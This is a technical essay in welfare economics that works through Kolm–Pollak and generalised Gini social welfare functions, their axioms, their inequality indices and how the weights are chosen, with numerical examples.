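The Pigou–Dalton principle rules out some of these cases. Moving 2 units from the best-off person to the worst-off turns A = (1, 5, 9) into (3, 5, 7). With λ = 0.1, this lowers Σ exp(λu_i) from 5.21 to 5.01, so the transfer makes the distribution worse under this ordering. The function exp(λt) gets steeper as t rises, so a unit adds more to the sum when it goes to someone who has more. The function −exp(−κt) gets flatter, so such transfers always increase its sum. The strict principle therefore leaves only the orderings with κ above 0, and the weak principle also allows utilitarianism.

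Blackorby and Bossert state that only utilitarianism and the Kolm–Pollak orderings with κ above 0 satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, full separability and translation invariance. But the ordering given by Σ exp(λu_i) with λ above 0 also satisfies all five axioms, so their theorem needs an added transfer condition, such as Pigou–Dalton, to exclude it.

To express the result in units of well-being, set exp(−κξ) equal to the average of the exp(−κu_i) and solve for ξ:

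ξ(u) = −(1/κ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−κu_i)].

This is the Kolm–Pollak function. Adding c to every level multiplies the average inside the brackets by exp(−κc), which raises ξ by exactly c.

### The unit of κ

At κ = 0.1, the exponentials for A are 0.905, 0.607 and 0.407. Their average is 0.639, and ξ is 4.47. For B = (3, 4, 5), the average is 0.673 and ξ is 3.97, so A is better. If everyone gains 10, the values of ξ become 14.47 and 13.97, and A is still better by half a unit. Under the geometric mean, the same addition changed the ranking from B over A to A over B.

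Multiplying every level by 10 reverses the choice. A becomes (10, 50, 90), with an equivalent of 20.8, and B becomes (30, 40, 50), with an equivalent of 36.9. In A, the person at 10 now dominates the sum, contributing exp(−1), or about 0.368, while the person at 90 contributes only exp(−9), or about 0.0001.

This does not happen when multiplying the levels by 10 only converts them to smaller units, such as euros to ten-cent pieces, because κ must then be converted too. The exponent κu must have no unit, so if u is in euros, κ is "per euro", and 0.1 per euro is 0.01 per ten-cent piece. With κ = 0.01, the larger numbers give equivalents of 44.7 and 39.7, and A is again better. Fleurbaey and Zambrano use the amount (ln 2)/κ, which they treat as a sum of income. At κ = 0.1 it is 6.93 units.

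If everyone's well-being really does become ten times as large, κ should stay the same and the reversal is genuine, because the gaps between people have grown tenfold and a Kolm–Pollak evaluator responds to the size of the gaps. Multiplying all levels by b while keeping κ fixed has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying κ by b. An "inequality aversion of 0.1" therefore does not specify how averse an evaluator is to inequality unless the scale of well-being is also given. Choosing κ for actual data takes some care and is discussed in the section on uses.

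### Between the mean and the minimum

The table gives the equivalents of A and B and the losses from inequality, μ − ξ, for different values of κ.

| κ | ξ of A | μ − ξ in A | ξ of B | μ − ξ in B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | A |
| 0.1 | 4.47 | 0.53 | 3.97 | 0.03 | A |
| 0.212 | 3.93 | 1.07 | 3.93 | 0.07 | tie |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 2.09 | 3.84 | 0.16 | B |
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.92 | 3.69 | 0.31 | B |
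| 10 | 1.11 | 3.89 | 3.11 | 0.89 | B |
| growing without limit | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | B |

As κ approaches 0, ξ approaches the mean. Expanding the exponentials for small κ gives the approximation

ξ ≈ μ − (κ/2) × variance,

so a mildly inequality-averse evaluator subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance is 10.67 in A and 0.67 in B. At κ = 0.1 the approximation gives 4.47 and 3.97, which agrees with the exact values to two decimal places.

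As κ grows, ξ approaches the level of the worst-off person. To see this, take that person's exponential out of the sum:

ξ(u) = u_(1) − (1/κ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−κ(u_i − u_(1)))].

Each exponential is at most 1, and the worst-off person's is exactly 1, so the average in the brackets lies between 1/n and 1. The equivalent therefore exceeds the minimum by at most (ln n)/κ. With three people and κ = 10, this bound is about 0.11.

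In a large population, the equivalent approaches the minimum more slowly than the table suggests. If one person in a million is at 0 and everyone else is at 100, κ = 1 gives an equivalent of 13.8, although κ = 1 is already strong inequality aversion for gaps of this size. The worst-off person's exponential has a weight of only one millionth in the average, and it matters here only because everyone else's exponentials are so small.

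Blackorby and Bossert describe the limit as maximin, which is right for the equivalents, but the rankings converge to those of leximin. For any two distributions that are not reorderings of each other, every sufficiently large κ gives the same ranking as leximin. For example, maximin is indifferent between (1, 5, 9) and (1, 6, 7), whereas Kolm–Pollak functions prefer the first when κ is below about 0.28 and the second, as leximin does, when κ is above that value. How large κ must be depends on the two distributions, so no single Kolm–Pollak function always agrees with leximin.

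### The absolute inequality index

Subtracting the equivalent from the mean gives the Kolm–Pollak index of inequality:

μ − ξ = (1/κ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(κ(μ − u_i))].

The index depends only on distances from the mean, so it is an absolute measure, and a Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers it. The survey note *Measuring Economic Inequalities* derives both this family of indices and Atkinson's from welfare functions in this way.

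Ebert considers two ways of isolating the welfare cost of inequality. The first adjusts all distributions to the same mean and compares their equivalents. For a mean of 10, A becomes (6, 10, 14), its equivalent at κ = 0.1 is 9.47, and the cost is 0.53. The second adjusts all distributions to the same equivalent and measures how much more well-being per person they contain than an equal distribution would need. For an equivalent of 10, A becomes (6.53, 10.53, 14.53), its mean is 10.53, and the cost is again 0.53. With relative measures, the two methods generally give different numbers but rank distributions by inequality in the same way.

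Since κ has a unit, judgements about which distribution is more unequal also depend on that unit. The distributions (0, 4, 5) and (1, 1, 7) both have a mean of 3. At κ = 0.1 their indices are 0.24 and 0.37, so (1, 1, 7) is more unequal. If every value is multiplied by 10 and κ stays at 0.1, the indices are 19.3 and 16.0, so (0, 40, 50) is more unequal than (10, 10, 70). For small κ the index behaves like the variance, and the person at 7 contributes most to it. For large κ it approaches the distance from the mean to the minimum, which is greater in the distribution with the person at 0. Changing the currency without converting κ therefore violates Zheng's condition that a change of currency must not alter which of two distributions is more unequal.

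### Computing the whole from its groups

Divide a population of n people into groups, such as regions. If group k has n_k people and its own equivalent is ξ_k, then the exponentials in that group add up to n_k exp(−κξ_k). The equivalent for the whole population is therefore

ξ = −(1/κ) ln[Σ_k (n_k/n) exp(−κξ_k)].

So an analyst who knows each region's size and equivalent needs no individual data to compute the national figure.

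If κ = 0.1 and the people in A at 1 and 5 form one group and the person at 9 another, the equivalent of (1, 5) is 2.80, and (2.80, 2.80, 9) has an equivalent of 4.47, the same as A. Using the first group's mean of 3 instead gives (3, 3, 9), which has a higher equivalent of 4.63 because the mean does not reflect the inequality within that group.

Ebert shows that the index splits in a similar way. Total inequality is the average inequality within groups, weighted by population share, plus the inequality between groups, computed as if everyone had their own group's equivalent. In the example, inequality is 0.20 within the first group and 0 within the second, so the within-group part is two-thirds of 0.20, or 0.13. The between-group part, the index of (2.80, 2.80, 9), is 0.39. The two parts add up to the 0.53 in the table, apart from rounding.

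The better-known decompositions, those of the generalised entropy indices, compare group means instead. Ebert prefers equivalents because the between-group part then compares the living standards that the groups actually attain. His relative indices decompose similarly, but their within-group weights generally add up to more than 1. The Kolm–Pollak weights are population shares, so they always add up to 1.

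With any separable welfare function, the national equivalent can be computed from the groups' equivalents, and this property can replace separability in the derivation. Suppose that, for any group and any population size, giving every member of the group the group's own equivalent never changes how good a distribution is. Together with continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity, this also implies that the ordering ranks distributions by a sum of f-values, including for societies of two people. Most generalised Gini functions lack the property because a person's weight depends on their position in the whole population, not just in their group.

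### Consumers, workers and inequality indices

One origin of the formula is the theory of consumer demand. Pollak (1971), in *Additive Utility Functions and Linear Engel Curves*, studied Engel curves, which show how much of a good a household buys at each level of income. Economists already knew that if utility is a sum of terms, one for each good, and spending on every good rises in proportion to income, then utility belongs to the Bergson family, whose terms are powers or logarithms. Pollak thought proportional spending a poor description of households, even as a first approximation. He listed all additive utility functions whose Engel curves are straight lines over some range, whether or not the lines pass through the origin, and proved the list complete.

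The exponential function is on that list. Let a consumer maximise −Σ exp(−κx_i), where x_i is the quantity of good i and p_i its price. At the optimum, the marginal utility of each good is proportional to its price, so exp(−κx_i) is proportional to p_i. When the budget grows and prices stay the same, all these exponentials shrink by the same factor, so all the quantities rise by the same amount. Each extra unit of money buys 1/(p_1 + … + p_n) more of every good.

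If we replace goods with people, this becomes a statement about justice, although Pollak's abstract does not mention social welfare. Suppose that raising well-being by one unit costs 1 unit of budget for Ana and 2 for Ben, perhaps because Ben is ill. A Kolm–Pollak planner will leave Ben somewhat worse off than Ana. But the planner splits every additional 3 units of budget into 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so each gains one unit of well-being, however large the budget already is. With a function from the Bergson family, which includes Atkinson's functions, both people's well-being would rise by the same percentage.

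Kolm came to the formula through his work on justice. His 1969 chapter was about the production of social justice, and in 1976 he argued for "leftist" measures. In *A Theoretical Treatment of Indices of Absolute Inequality* (1980), Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson call a welfare function "translatable" if its ranking is translation invariant. D'Aspremont and Gevers credit them with showing, in this paper and another from 1982, that separability narrows the large class of translatable functions to specific formulas.

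Blackorby and Donaldson (1980), in *Ethical Indices for the Measurement of Poverty*, extended the idea to poverty. They generalised Amartya Sen's poverty index, which is relative and corresponds to a Gini welfare function, and showed that every translatable welfare function has exactly one corresponding absolute poverty index.

### Inequality aversion and risk aversion

The same formula appears in the theory of choice under risk. Suppose someone evaluates a gamble by the average of f(t) over its possible outcomes. Their absolute risk aversion at a level t is −f″(t)/f′(t), the proportional rate at which the value of an extra unit falls as t rises. For f(t) = −exp(−κt), the first derivative is κ exp(−κt) and the second is −κ² exp(−κt), so absolute risk aversion is κ at every level.

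The Kolm–Pollak equivalent of a distribution therefore equals the certainty equivalent of a gamble that gives an equal chance of each level in the distribution, for a person with constant absolute risk aversion κ. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that this person would accept in exchange for the gamble. At κ = 0.1, equal chances of 1 and 9 are worth 4.22 for certain, and equal chances of 101 and 109 are worth 104.22. In both cases, the person accepts 0.78 less than the mean to avoid the risk. Translation invariance is the corresponding claim about inequality, that the loss from a gap of 8 between two people is the same wherever on the scale the gap lies.

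Economists have often moved ideas between the study of risk and the study of inequality. In *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality*, Joseph Stiglitz recalls that he and Michael Rothschild had asked when one distribution is riskier than another for every risk-averse person. Atkinson noticed that their criterion could also be used to judge when one income distribution is more unequal than another.

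Inequality aversion and risk aversion can differ even though they share the same mathematics. John Harsanyi suggested that they are the same, an idea d'Aspremont and Gevers call tempting. But suppose the levels u_i measure well-being in such a way that a rational person, choosing for themselves, would maximise its average over the possible outcomes. Then the scale already reflects their dislike of gambling with money, and they are neutral towards risk in well-being. If inequality aversion were only risk aversion, κ would have to be 0 on this scale, which gives utilitarianism. A positive κ therefore expresses a further ethical judgement, that a unit of well-being matters more when it goes to someone who has less.

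## Rank-dependent weights and the generalised Gini family

A generalised Gini function sorts the levels in a distribution from the worst-off person to the best-off and takes a weighted sum:

ξ(u) = w_1 u_(1) + w_2 u_(2) + … + w_n u_(n), where w_1 ≥ w_2 ≥ … ≥ w_n ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1.

The worst-off person has weight w_1 whether they are slightly or far behind everyone else. Since the weights sum to 1, the score is c when everyone has c, so the score of any distribution is its equally distributed equivalent.

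Equal weights give the mean, and weights of 1, 0, …, 0 give maximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers count both as members of the family. In *The Measurement of Welfare Change* (2018), Bossert and Dutta require positive and strictly decreasing weights, which excludes both.

### The ordinary Gini function

The family takes its name from the Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of income inequality. The coefficient is the average gap between two people, taken over all n² ordered pairs (including each person paired with themselves), divided by twice the mean. In A = (1, 5, 9) the gaps are 4, 4 and 8. Each occurs twice among the nine pairs, so the average gap is 32/9 and the coefficient is 0.356. In B = (3, 4, 5) the coefficient is 0.111.

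Multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient gives 29/9, or 3.22, for A and 32/9, or 3.56, for B. The generalised Gini function with weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 gives exactly the same scores:

- A: (5 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 9)/9 = 29/9
- B: (5 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 5)/9 = 32/9

So B is better under the ordinary Gini function. The two calculations agree for every distribution, because the smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. The average of the smaller level over all pairs is therefore the mean minus half the average gap, which equals the mean times (1 − the Gini coefficient).

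We can also find this average by counting the pairs in which each person's level is the smaller one. The person in position k has the smaller level in one pair with themselves and in two pairs with each of the n − k people above them. Their weight is therefore [2(n − k) + 1]/n², which for three people gives 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The ordinary Gini score is the expected level of the worse-off of two people drawn at random, if the same person can be drawn twice.

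### Weymark's axiom

Two distributions are *comonotonic* if a single ranking of people from worst-off to best-off fits both. A and B are comonotonic, but (1, 5, 9) and (5, 1, 9) are not. Weymark's 1981 characterisation of the family relies on a condition called "weak independence of income source". It requires that if one ranking fits the distributions u, v and h, then u is at least as good as v if and only if u + h is at least as good as v + h. For example, u and v could be distributions of wages, and h a distribution of dividends.

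Suppose A and B are wages, and only the best-off person receives dividends, so that dividends are (0, 0, 10). The totals are then (1, 5, 19) and (3, 4, 15), with ordinary Gini scores of 39/9 and 42/9, so B is still ahead by 3/9. The Kolm–Pollak function with κ = 0.1 violates the axiom. It ranks A above B on wages alone but B above A once dividends are included, with equivalents of 6.07 for B and 5.91 for A. The best-off person loses 4 units in moving from A to B, and the Kolm–Pollak function gives this loss less weight when that person starts from 19 than from 9. The ordinary Gini function gives each unit the best-off person loses a weight of 1/9, however far ahead that person is.

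Without the restriction to comonotonic distributions, the axiom would amount to giving each person a separate zero, which leads to utilitarianism. The restriction matters because a source that favours the poor can offset inequality in another source. Adding (8, 0, −8) to A and B gives (9, 5, 1) and (11, 4, −3). The ordinary Gini scores are now 29/9 and 8/9, so A is better. The addition only reverses the order of the people in A, but in B it creates a much larger gap than the one it removes.

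Bossert and Dutta's work on welfare changes suggests a separate argument for the family. Suppose two countries each move from one income distribution to another, and the change in income at each position is the same in both. Bossert and Dutta show that if welfare must then change by the same amount in both countries, and more income is better, the welfare function is linear on ordered distributions. The requirement of equal welfare changes is quite demanding, though it may seem natural. If the worst-off person's income rises from 0 to 1 in one country and from 100 to 101 in the other, and no one else's income changes, welfare must rise by the same amount in both. Someone who thinks the gain at 0 is more urgent has a reason to reject both this requirement and Weymark's axiom.

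### From the axiom to the weights

An ordering that satisfies anonymity, continuity, weak Pareto and Weymark's axiom ranks distributions by a weighted sum of ordered levels, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Miranda, Grabisch and Gil (2007) report in *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities* that Weymark's own theorem uses no Pareto condition, so its weights can be any real numbers. With weights 1, 0 and −1, for example, only the gap between the best-off and worst-off matters, so everyone at 1 is as good as everyone at 9, a ranking that weak Pareto excludes.

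The proof begins with distributions that are already in order, u_1 ≤ … ≤ u_n, which are all comonotonic. On this set, the axiom makes indifference surfaces flat. Let u and v be equally good, with midpoint m = u/2 + v/2, and suppose that u is better than m. Since u = u/2 + u/2, both u and m contain the source u/2, and removing it shows that u/2 is better than v/2. But v is as good as u, so v is also better than m, and removing their common source v/2 shows that v/2 is better than u/2, a contradiction. The same argument shows that m cannot be better than u, so m is exactly as good as u and v.

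Repeating this for the midpoints of each half, and so on, gives a dense set of equally good points on the line between u and v, and continuity extends the result to the whole line. Under the ordinary Gini function, for example, (1, 5, 9) and (2, 4, 7) both score 29/9, and so does their midpoint, (1.5, 4.5, 8). The surfaces are also parallel, because adding the same ordered distribution to every point on one surface gives points that are as good as each other.

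To find the weights, let ξ(u) be the equally distributed equivalent of u, which exists because of continuity and weak Pareto. By definition, u is as good as everyone having ξ(u). Adding v to both shows that u + v is as good as v with ξ(u) more for everyone. But v is as good as everyone having ξ(v), and adding ξ(u) to every level in both shows that u + v is as good as everyone having ξ(u) + ξ(v). Therefore

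ξ(u + v) = ξ(u) + ξ(v), for all ordered u and v.

Every ordered distribution is a sum of simple ones. For A, the decomposition is

(1, 5, 9) = 1 × (1, 1, 1) + 4 × (0, 1, 1) + 4 × (0, 0, 1).

Let s_k be the equivalent of the distribution in which everyone from position k upwards has 1 and everyone below has 0. The additive equation, with continuity, implies that multiplying such a distribution by a positive number multiplies its equivalent by the same number. So the equivalent of A is s_1 + 4s_2 + 4s_3, where s_1 = 1 because everyone has 1. In general,

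ξ(u) = u_1 + (u_2 − u_1) s_2 + … + (u_n − u_(n−1)) s_n.

Collecting the terms that contain u_k gives the weight w_k = s_k − s_(k+1), with s_(n+1) = 0. The weights sum to s_1 = 1. No weight is negative, because (0, 1, 1), for example, cannot be worse than (0, 0, 1). For the ordinary Gini function, the values of s are 1, 4/9 and 1/9, so the equivalent of A is 1 + 16/9 + 4/9 = 29/9.

Anonymity extends the formula to all distributions, since each is as good as its sorted version. With two people and weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the indifference curve through (2, 2) runs straight from (1, 5) to (2, 2), then straight from (2, 2) to (5, 1). It bends at (2, 2), where the two people are equal and their ranks switch.

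### Why both invariance properties follow

A distribution in which everyone has c is comonotonic with every other distribution. Adding c to everyone's level is therefore a special case of adding an income source, so translation invariance follows from Weymark's axiom and anonymity.

Scale invariance also follows. Doubling everyone's level means adding a second source identical to the first, and every distribution is comonotonic with itself, so ξ(2u) = ξ(u) + ξ(u) = 2ξ(u). The same reasoning gives ξ(λu) = λξ(u) for every positive rational λ, and continuity extends this to every positive real λ. Bossert and Dutta do assume a form of scale invariance, to simplify Weymark's argument. They measure the size of welfare changes as well as ranking distributions, and their other axioms allow scores that rank distributions correctly but do not grow in proportion to incomes.

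Unlike κ, the weights have no unit, so they stay the same when the currency changes. Multiplying A and B by 10 gives ordinary Gini scores of 32.2 and 35.6, so B remains better, even if everyone really is ten times better off. A generalised Gini function therefore cannot represent the view that equality becomes more urgent relative to the average when all gaps widen tenfold.

### Falling weights and equalising transfers

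A generalised Gini function satisfies the weak Pigou–Dalton principle exactly when the weights do not rise with rank. If a small amount t goes from the person in position j to the person in a lower position i, and nobody changes position, the score changes by t(w_i − w_j). The transfer would reduce welfare if w_j were larger than w_i, so the principle rules this out.

If the weights never rise from the worst-off to the best-off position, no Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers welfare, even if the recipient overtakes other people. Any such transfer can be split into small steps. The recipient and the donor may change positions between steps, but the recipient never ends up above the donor, so each step benefits someone whose weight is at least as large as the donor's. If the weights strictly fall, every such transfer raises welfare, as the strict principle requires. In A, moving 2 units from the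 best-off to the worst-off person raises the ordinary Gini score by 2 × (5/9 − 1/9), from 29/9 to 37/9. With the weights reversed, the same transfer would lower the score from 61/9 to 53/9.

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, use another way of writing the function, which shows when all members of the family agree. Let S_k be the sum of the k lowest levels. Then

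ξ(u) = (w_1 − w_2) S_1 + (w_2 − w_3) S_2 + … + w_n S_n,

and none of the coefficients is negative if the weights do not rise. A distribution whose sums S_k are all at least as high as another's is therefore at least as good under every generalised Gini function. The sums are 1, 6 and 15 for A and 3, 7 and 12 for B. B has more at the first two positions and A has more in total, so the family is divided. B is better if and only if 2w_1 is larger than w_2 + 4w_3.

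### The least favourable assignment of weights

When the weights do not rise with rank, the function can also be computed without sorting anyone. Assign the n weights to the n people in every possible way, calculate the weighted sum each time, and take the smallest result. For A and the ordinary Gini weights there are six assignments:

| Weight on the person at 1 | Weight on the person at 5 | Weight on the person at 9 | Weighted sum |
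|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 29/9 |
| 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 37/9 |
| 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 37/9 |
| 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 53/9 |
| 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 53/9 |
| 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 61/9 |

The smallest sum is 29/9, the ordinary Gini score. In general, the sum is smallest when the largest weight is on the worst-off person, the next largest on the next worst-off, and so on. If a better-off person has a larger weight than a worse-off person, swapping their weights lowers the sum by the difference between the weights times the difference between the levels. Such swaps can continue until the weights are in this order. If the weights rose with rank at some point, the rank formula would not give the minimum.

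*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) uses this form to show that generalised Gini functions are concave, as any minimum of weighted sums is. Concavity means that the average of two distributions scores at least as high as the average of their scores. The form also implies that if every measured level is wrong by at most ε, the welfare score is wrong by at most ε, because each weighted sum is wrong by at most ε and so is the smallest.

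For any two income sources, the combined score is at least the sum of the separate scores:

ξ(u + v) ≥ ξ(u) + ξ(v).

The two sides are equal when the sources are comonotonic, because the same assignment of weights gives the minimum for both sources. When the sources favour different people, they can offset each other. Adding (9, 5, 1) to A gives everyone 10, so the combined score is 10, but each source alone scores only 3.22. Weymark's axiom applies where no such offsetting occurs. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* takes the minimum over more general sets of weights. This gives a wider family, whose members need not be linear even when people's order stays the same.

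### Why a third person matters

Generalised Gini functions violate full separability unless all the weights are equal, because the ranking of two options can depend on the level of someone who has the same level in both. With three people, the ordinary Gini weights without the divisor are 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. Suppose two people could have either (2, 6) or (3, 4), and the third person's level is the same in both cases. If the third person has 1, the weighted sums are 17 for (2, 6) and 18 for (3, 4), so (3, 4) is better. If the third person has 10, the sums are 38 and 37, so (2, 6) is better.

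| Third person's level | Score with (2, 6) | Score with (3, 4) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 | (3, 4) |
| 10 | 38 | 37 | (2, 6) |

Moving two people from (2, 6) to (3, 4) gives the worse-off person 1 more unit and takes 2 from the other. If a third person is at 0, the two hold the second and third positions, with weights of 3 and 1, so the gain is worth 3 and the loss 2. If the third person is at 10, the two hold the first and second positions, with weights of 5 and 3, so the gain is worth 5 and the loss 6. Under a Kolm–Pollak function, the third person's exponential would be the same on both sides of the comparison and cancel.

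All unequal positive weights have this problem. With three people, the weight on the worse-off of any two, relative to the better-off, is w_2/w_3 if the third person is below both, w_1/w_2 if the third is above both, and w_1/w_3 if the third is between them. Full separability requires these ratios to be equal. But w_1/w_3 is the product of the other two, so if each ratio is r, then r = r². Since the weights are positive, r = 1 and the weights are all equal.

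Generalised Gini functions still satisfy *rank-ordered separability*, which is full separability among distributions in which people stand in the same order. In the example, (2, 6) would still be better whether the third person had 10 or 1,000. That preference can change only if the third person moves past one of the others. An analyst who evaluates a programme with such a function therefore needs to know where the participants stand in the whole population, even if the programme affects nobody else.

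### Yaari's dual theory

The generalised Gini functions also have a counterpart in the theory of choice under risk, the "dual" to expected utility theory that Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987. A person in Yaari's theory distorts the probabilities and leaves the payoffs as they are, whereas expected utility is an average of transformed payoffs.

A gamble that pays 1, 5 or 9 with equal probability gives the gambler at least 1 for certain, 4 more with probability 2/3, and another 4 with probability 1/3. In Yaari's theory, the gamble is worth 1 + 4f(2/3) + 4f(1/3), where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. If f(p) = p, this is the mean, 5. If f(p) = p², a 2/3 chance counts as 4/9 and a 1/3 chance as 1/9, so the gamble is worth 29/9, the ordinary Gini score of A.

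The distorted probabilities are the numbers s_k from the proof. Gajdos (2002), in *Measuring Inequalities without Linearity in Envy*, accordingly writes the weights as

w_k = f((n − k + 1)/n) − f((n − k)/n).

The weights fall with rank if f gets steeper as p increases, and a single f gives the weights for every population size. In this setting, Weymark's axiom is about adding the same payoffs to two gambles. Comonotonic payoffs are high and low in the same circumstances, so neither insures against the other.

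Yaari applied the theory to inequality in *A controversial proposal concerning inequality measurement* (1988), which characterises the linear inequality measures by axioms on a policymaker's preferences. The controversial proposal was to infer those preferences from the tax system, on the principle that taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone.

Distorting probabilities can also separate views about equality that a sum of transformed incomes cannot distinguish. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition*, point out that an equalising transfer can widen some gaps. If the best-off person in A gives 1 unit to the middle person, the result is (1, 6, 8), which leaves the worst-off person further behind the middle one. Someone might therefore require only that inequality falls when every gap narrows and the mean stays the same.

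Chateauneuf and Moyes show that, for a sum of f(u_i), requiring approval only of changes that keep the mean constant and narrow all the gaps leads to the same functions as the Pigou–Dalton principle. With rank-dependent weights, this weaker requirement allows more functions. Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 satisfy it, but they lower the score from 3.8 to 3.6 in the move from (1, 5, 9) to (1, 6, 8), which the Pigou–Dalton principle favours. The weight rises from the second position to the third, so this function lies outside the generalised Gini family.

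### Ben Porath and Gilboa's transfers

Weymark's axiom leaves the weights open. Ben Porath and Gilboa (1994), in *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off*, narrow them down with an axiom about transfers. They begin with distributions that have the same total income and then extend the axioms to all distributions. Two of the conditions do most of the work:

- Giving the same amount to the same person in two ordered distributions does not change their ranking, provided nobody changes position. This is Weymark's axiom applied to one person at a time.
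- The effect of a transfer between neighbours in the order does not depend on where in the order they stand.

Moving t units from position k + 1 to position k raises the score by t(w_k − w_(k+1)). If this gain is the same everywhere, the weights must fall in equal steps. Miranda and colleagues state the resulting theorem. Together with anonymity, continuity, strong Pareto and a preference for equalising transfers, these conditions hold if and only if the ordering ranks distributions by

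total income − δ × (the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people),

for some δ between 0 and 1/(n − 1). At the upper limit the best-off person's weight would reach 0, and beyond it a gain for that person would make society worse off. Bortot and Marques Pereira (2012), in *The Generalized Gini Welfare Function in the Framework of Symmetric Choquet Integration*, express the same idea as the mean minus a multiple of the Gini index.

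The ordinary Gini function has δ = 1/n for n people. Every positive δ ranks distributions with the same total income in the same order, but a larger δ gives more weight to equality relative to total income. The gaps between people's incomes add up to 16 in A and 4 in B, so A scores 15 − 16δ and B scores 12 − 4δ. A scores higher when δ is below 1/4, and B when it is above. With three people, the ordinary Gini function has δ = 1/3, so it ranks B higher.

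Do and Usunier, who want recommender systems to distribute exposure more equally among items, associate the Gini index with weights proportional to n, n − 1, …, 1. For three people these weights are 3, 2 and 1, which corresponds to δ = 1/4, and A and B tie with 22 points each. Total exposure is fixed in their application, so these weights give the same ranking as the ordinary Gini weights. They would not do so for policies that change the total.

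Wei (2026), in *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, derives the Gini coefficient without any axiom about transfers between neighbours. The paper ranks Lorenz curves, which show the share of total income that goes to the poorest tenth, fifth or any other fraction of the population. Two curves can be averaged vertically, by taking the mean of their income shares at each population share, or horizontally, by taking the mean of their population shares at each income share. Suppose that the ranking is continuous, that not all curves are ranked equally, and that a higher curve is never worse. If averaging two curves with the same third curve, vertically or horizontally, also never changes their ranking, then the ranking depends only on the area under the curve, and hence on the Gini coefficient.

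Rolf Aaberge had tried to prove this with a separate theorem for each kind of averaging, but Wei found counterexamples to both theorems in earlier work. Vertical averaging alone permits weights that grow so quickly towards the poorest people that their total is infinite, even though every Lorenz curve still gets a finite score. The new proof needs both kinds of averaging together to exclude such weights. Since Lorenz curves contain no information about the mean, the theorem does not settle the trade-off between total income and equality.

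Gajdos gives a reason to doubt that the weights should fall in equal steps. Any generalised Gini function can be written as a weighted sum over all groups of people, where each group is valued at the level of its worst-off member. With three people, the ordinary Gini function puts a weight of 1/9 on each person, 2/9 on each pair, and nothing on the group of three. Following Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, Gajdos interprets the weight on pairs as concern about envy. In the distribution (0, 1, 1), the first person's envy is then their envy of the second person plus their envy of the third. But someone who is worse off than everybody else may well feel worse than this sum suggests.

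Putting some weight on the group of three reflects this idea. With 0.1 on each person, 0.2 on each pair and 0.1 on the whole group, the position weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Moving one unit from the middle person to the worst-off now raises the score by 0.3, while moving one from the best-off to the middle person raises it by only 0.2.

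## Choosing the weights

Weymark's axiom allows any weights that never rise from the worst-off to the best-off, separately for each population size. An analyst could use weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three people and equal weights for six, and so care about inequality among three people but not among six. Conditions that link populations of different sizes rule this out. If a single series of weights is also used for every population, one of these conditions leaves only one number to choose.

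### Copying a whole population

Under the *replication principle*, copying a whole population leaves its equally distributed equivalent unchanged. For example, (1, 1, 5, 5, 9, 9) must have the same equivalent as A = (1, 5, 9). The ordinary Gini function satisfies the principle. Its weights for six people are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 36, so the doubled A scores 116/36, or 3.22, the same as A.

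The weights 3, 2 and 1, which Do and Usunier associate with the Gini index, do not satisfy it. With three people, A and B = (3, 4, 5) tie at 22/6, or 3.67. Duplicating each person gives six people, and the corresponding weights are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, divided by 21. A then scores 3.48 and B scores 3.62, so they no longer tie.

Replication alone still permits many kinds of weights. Suppose a fraction p of the population has 1 and everyone else has 0. Any two such populations with the same p have a common replica, so their score is a function of p alone, f(p). In Yaari's theory, f is the function that distorts probabilities. Replication amounts to using the same f for every population size, but it does not determine the exact shape of f.

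In small groups, the replication principle conflicts with the usual explanation of the Gini coefficient, which goes back to Gini himself, that it is 1 when one person has everything. With two people it is only 0.5, because (0, 10) must be as unequal as (0, 0, 10, 10), where half the population shares everything equally. Bowles and Carlin, who have debated the principle with the economist Debraj Ray, recall that students taught the usual explanation could not solve the toy problems they had been set.

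If the Gini coefficient excludes pairs that match a person with themselves, it rises to 1 for (0, 10) but only to 0.67 for (0, 0, 10, 10), so copying a population reduces its measured inequality. The corresponding welfare function also violates strong Pareto, because its weights for three people are 4/6, 2/6 and 0, with the zero on the best-off person. This is a problem even for someone who welcomes the effect of copying on the grounds that a destitute person with a destitute companion is less isolated.

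### One series for every population size

Suppose that an analyst fixes one series of weights a_1, a_2, a_3, … and applies it from the best-off person down, whatever the size of the population. The best-off person gets a_1, the next a_2, and so on, and the analyst divides by the total,

A(n) = a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n.

(The function A(n) is unrelated to the distribution A.) The ordinary Gini function uses the weights 1, 3, 5, 7, …, whose running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, ….

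Multiplying the whole series by a constant does not affect the scores, so let a_1 = 1. If one person among n has 1 and the others have 0, the score is 1/A(n). Copying this population m times gives m people with 1 among mn people, and the score is A(m)/A(mn). By replication the two scores are equal, so

A(mn) = A(m) A(n).

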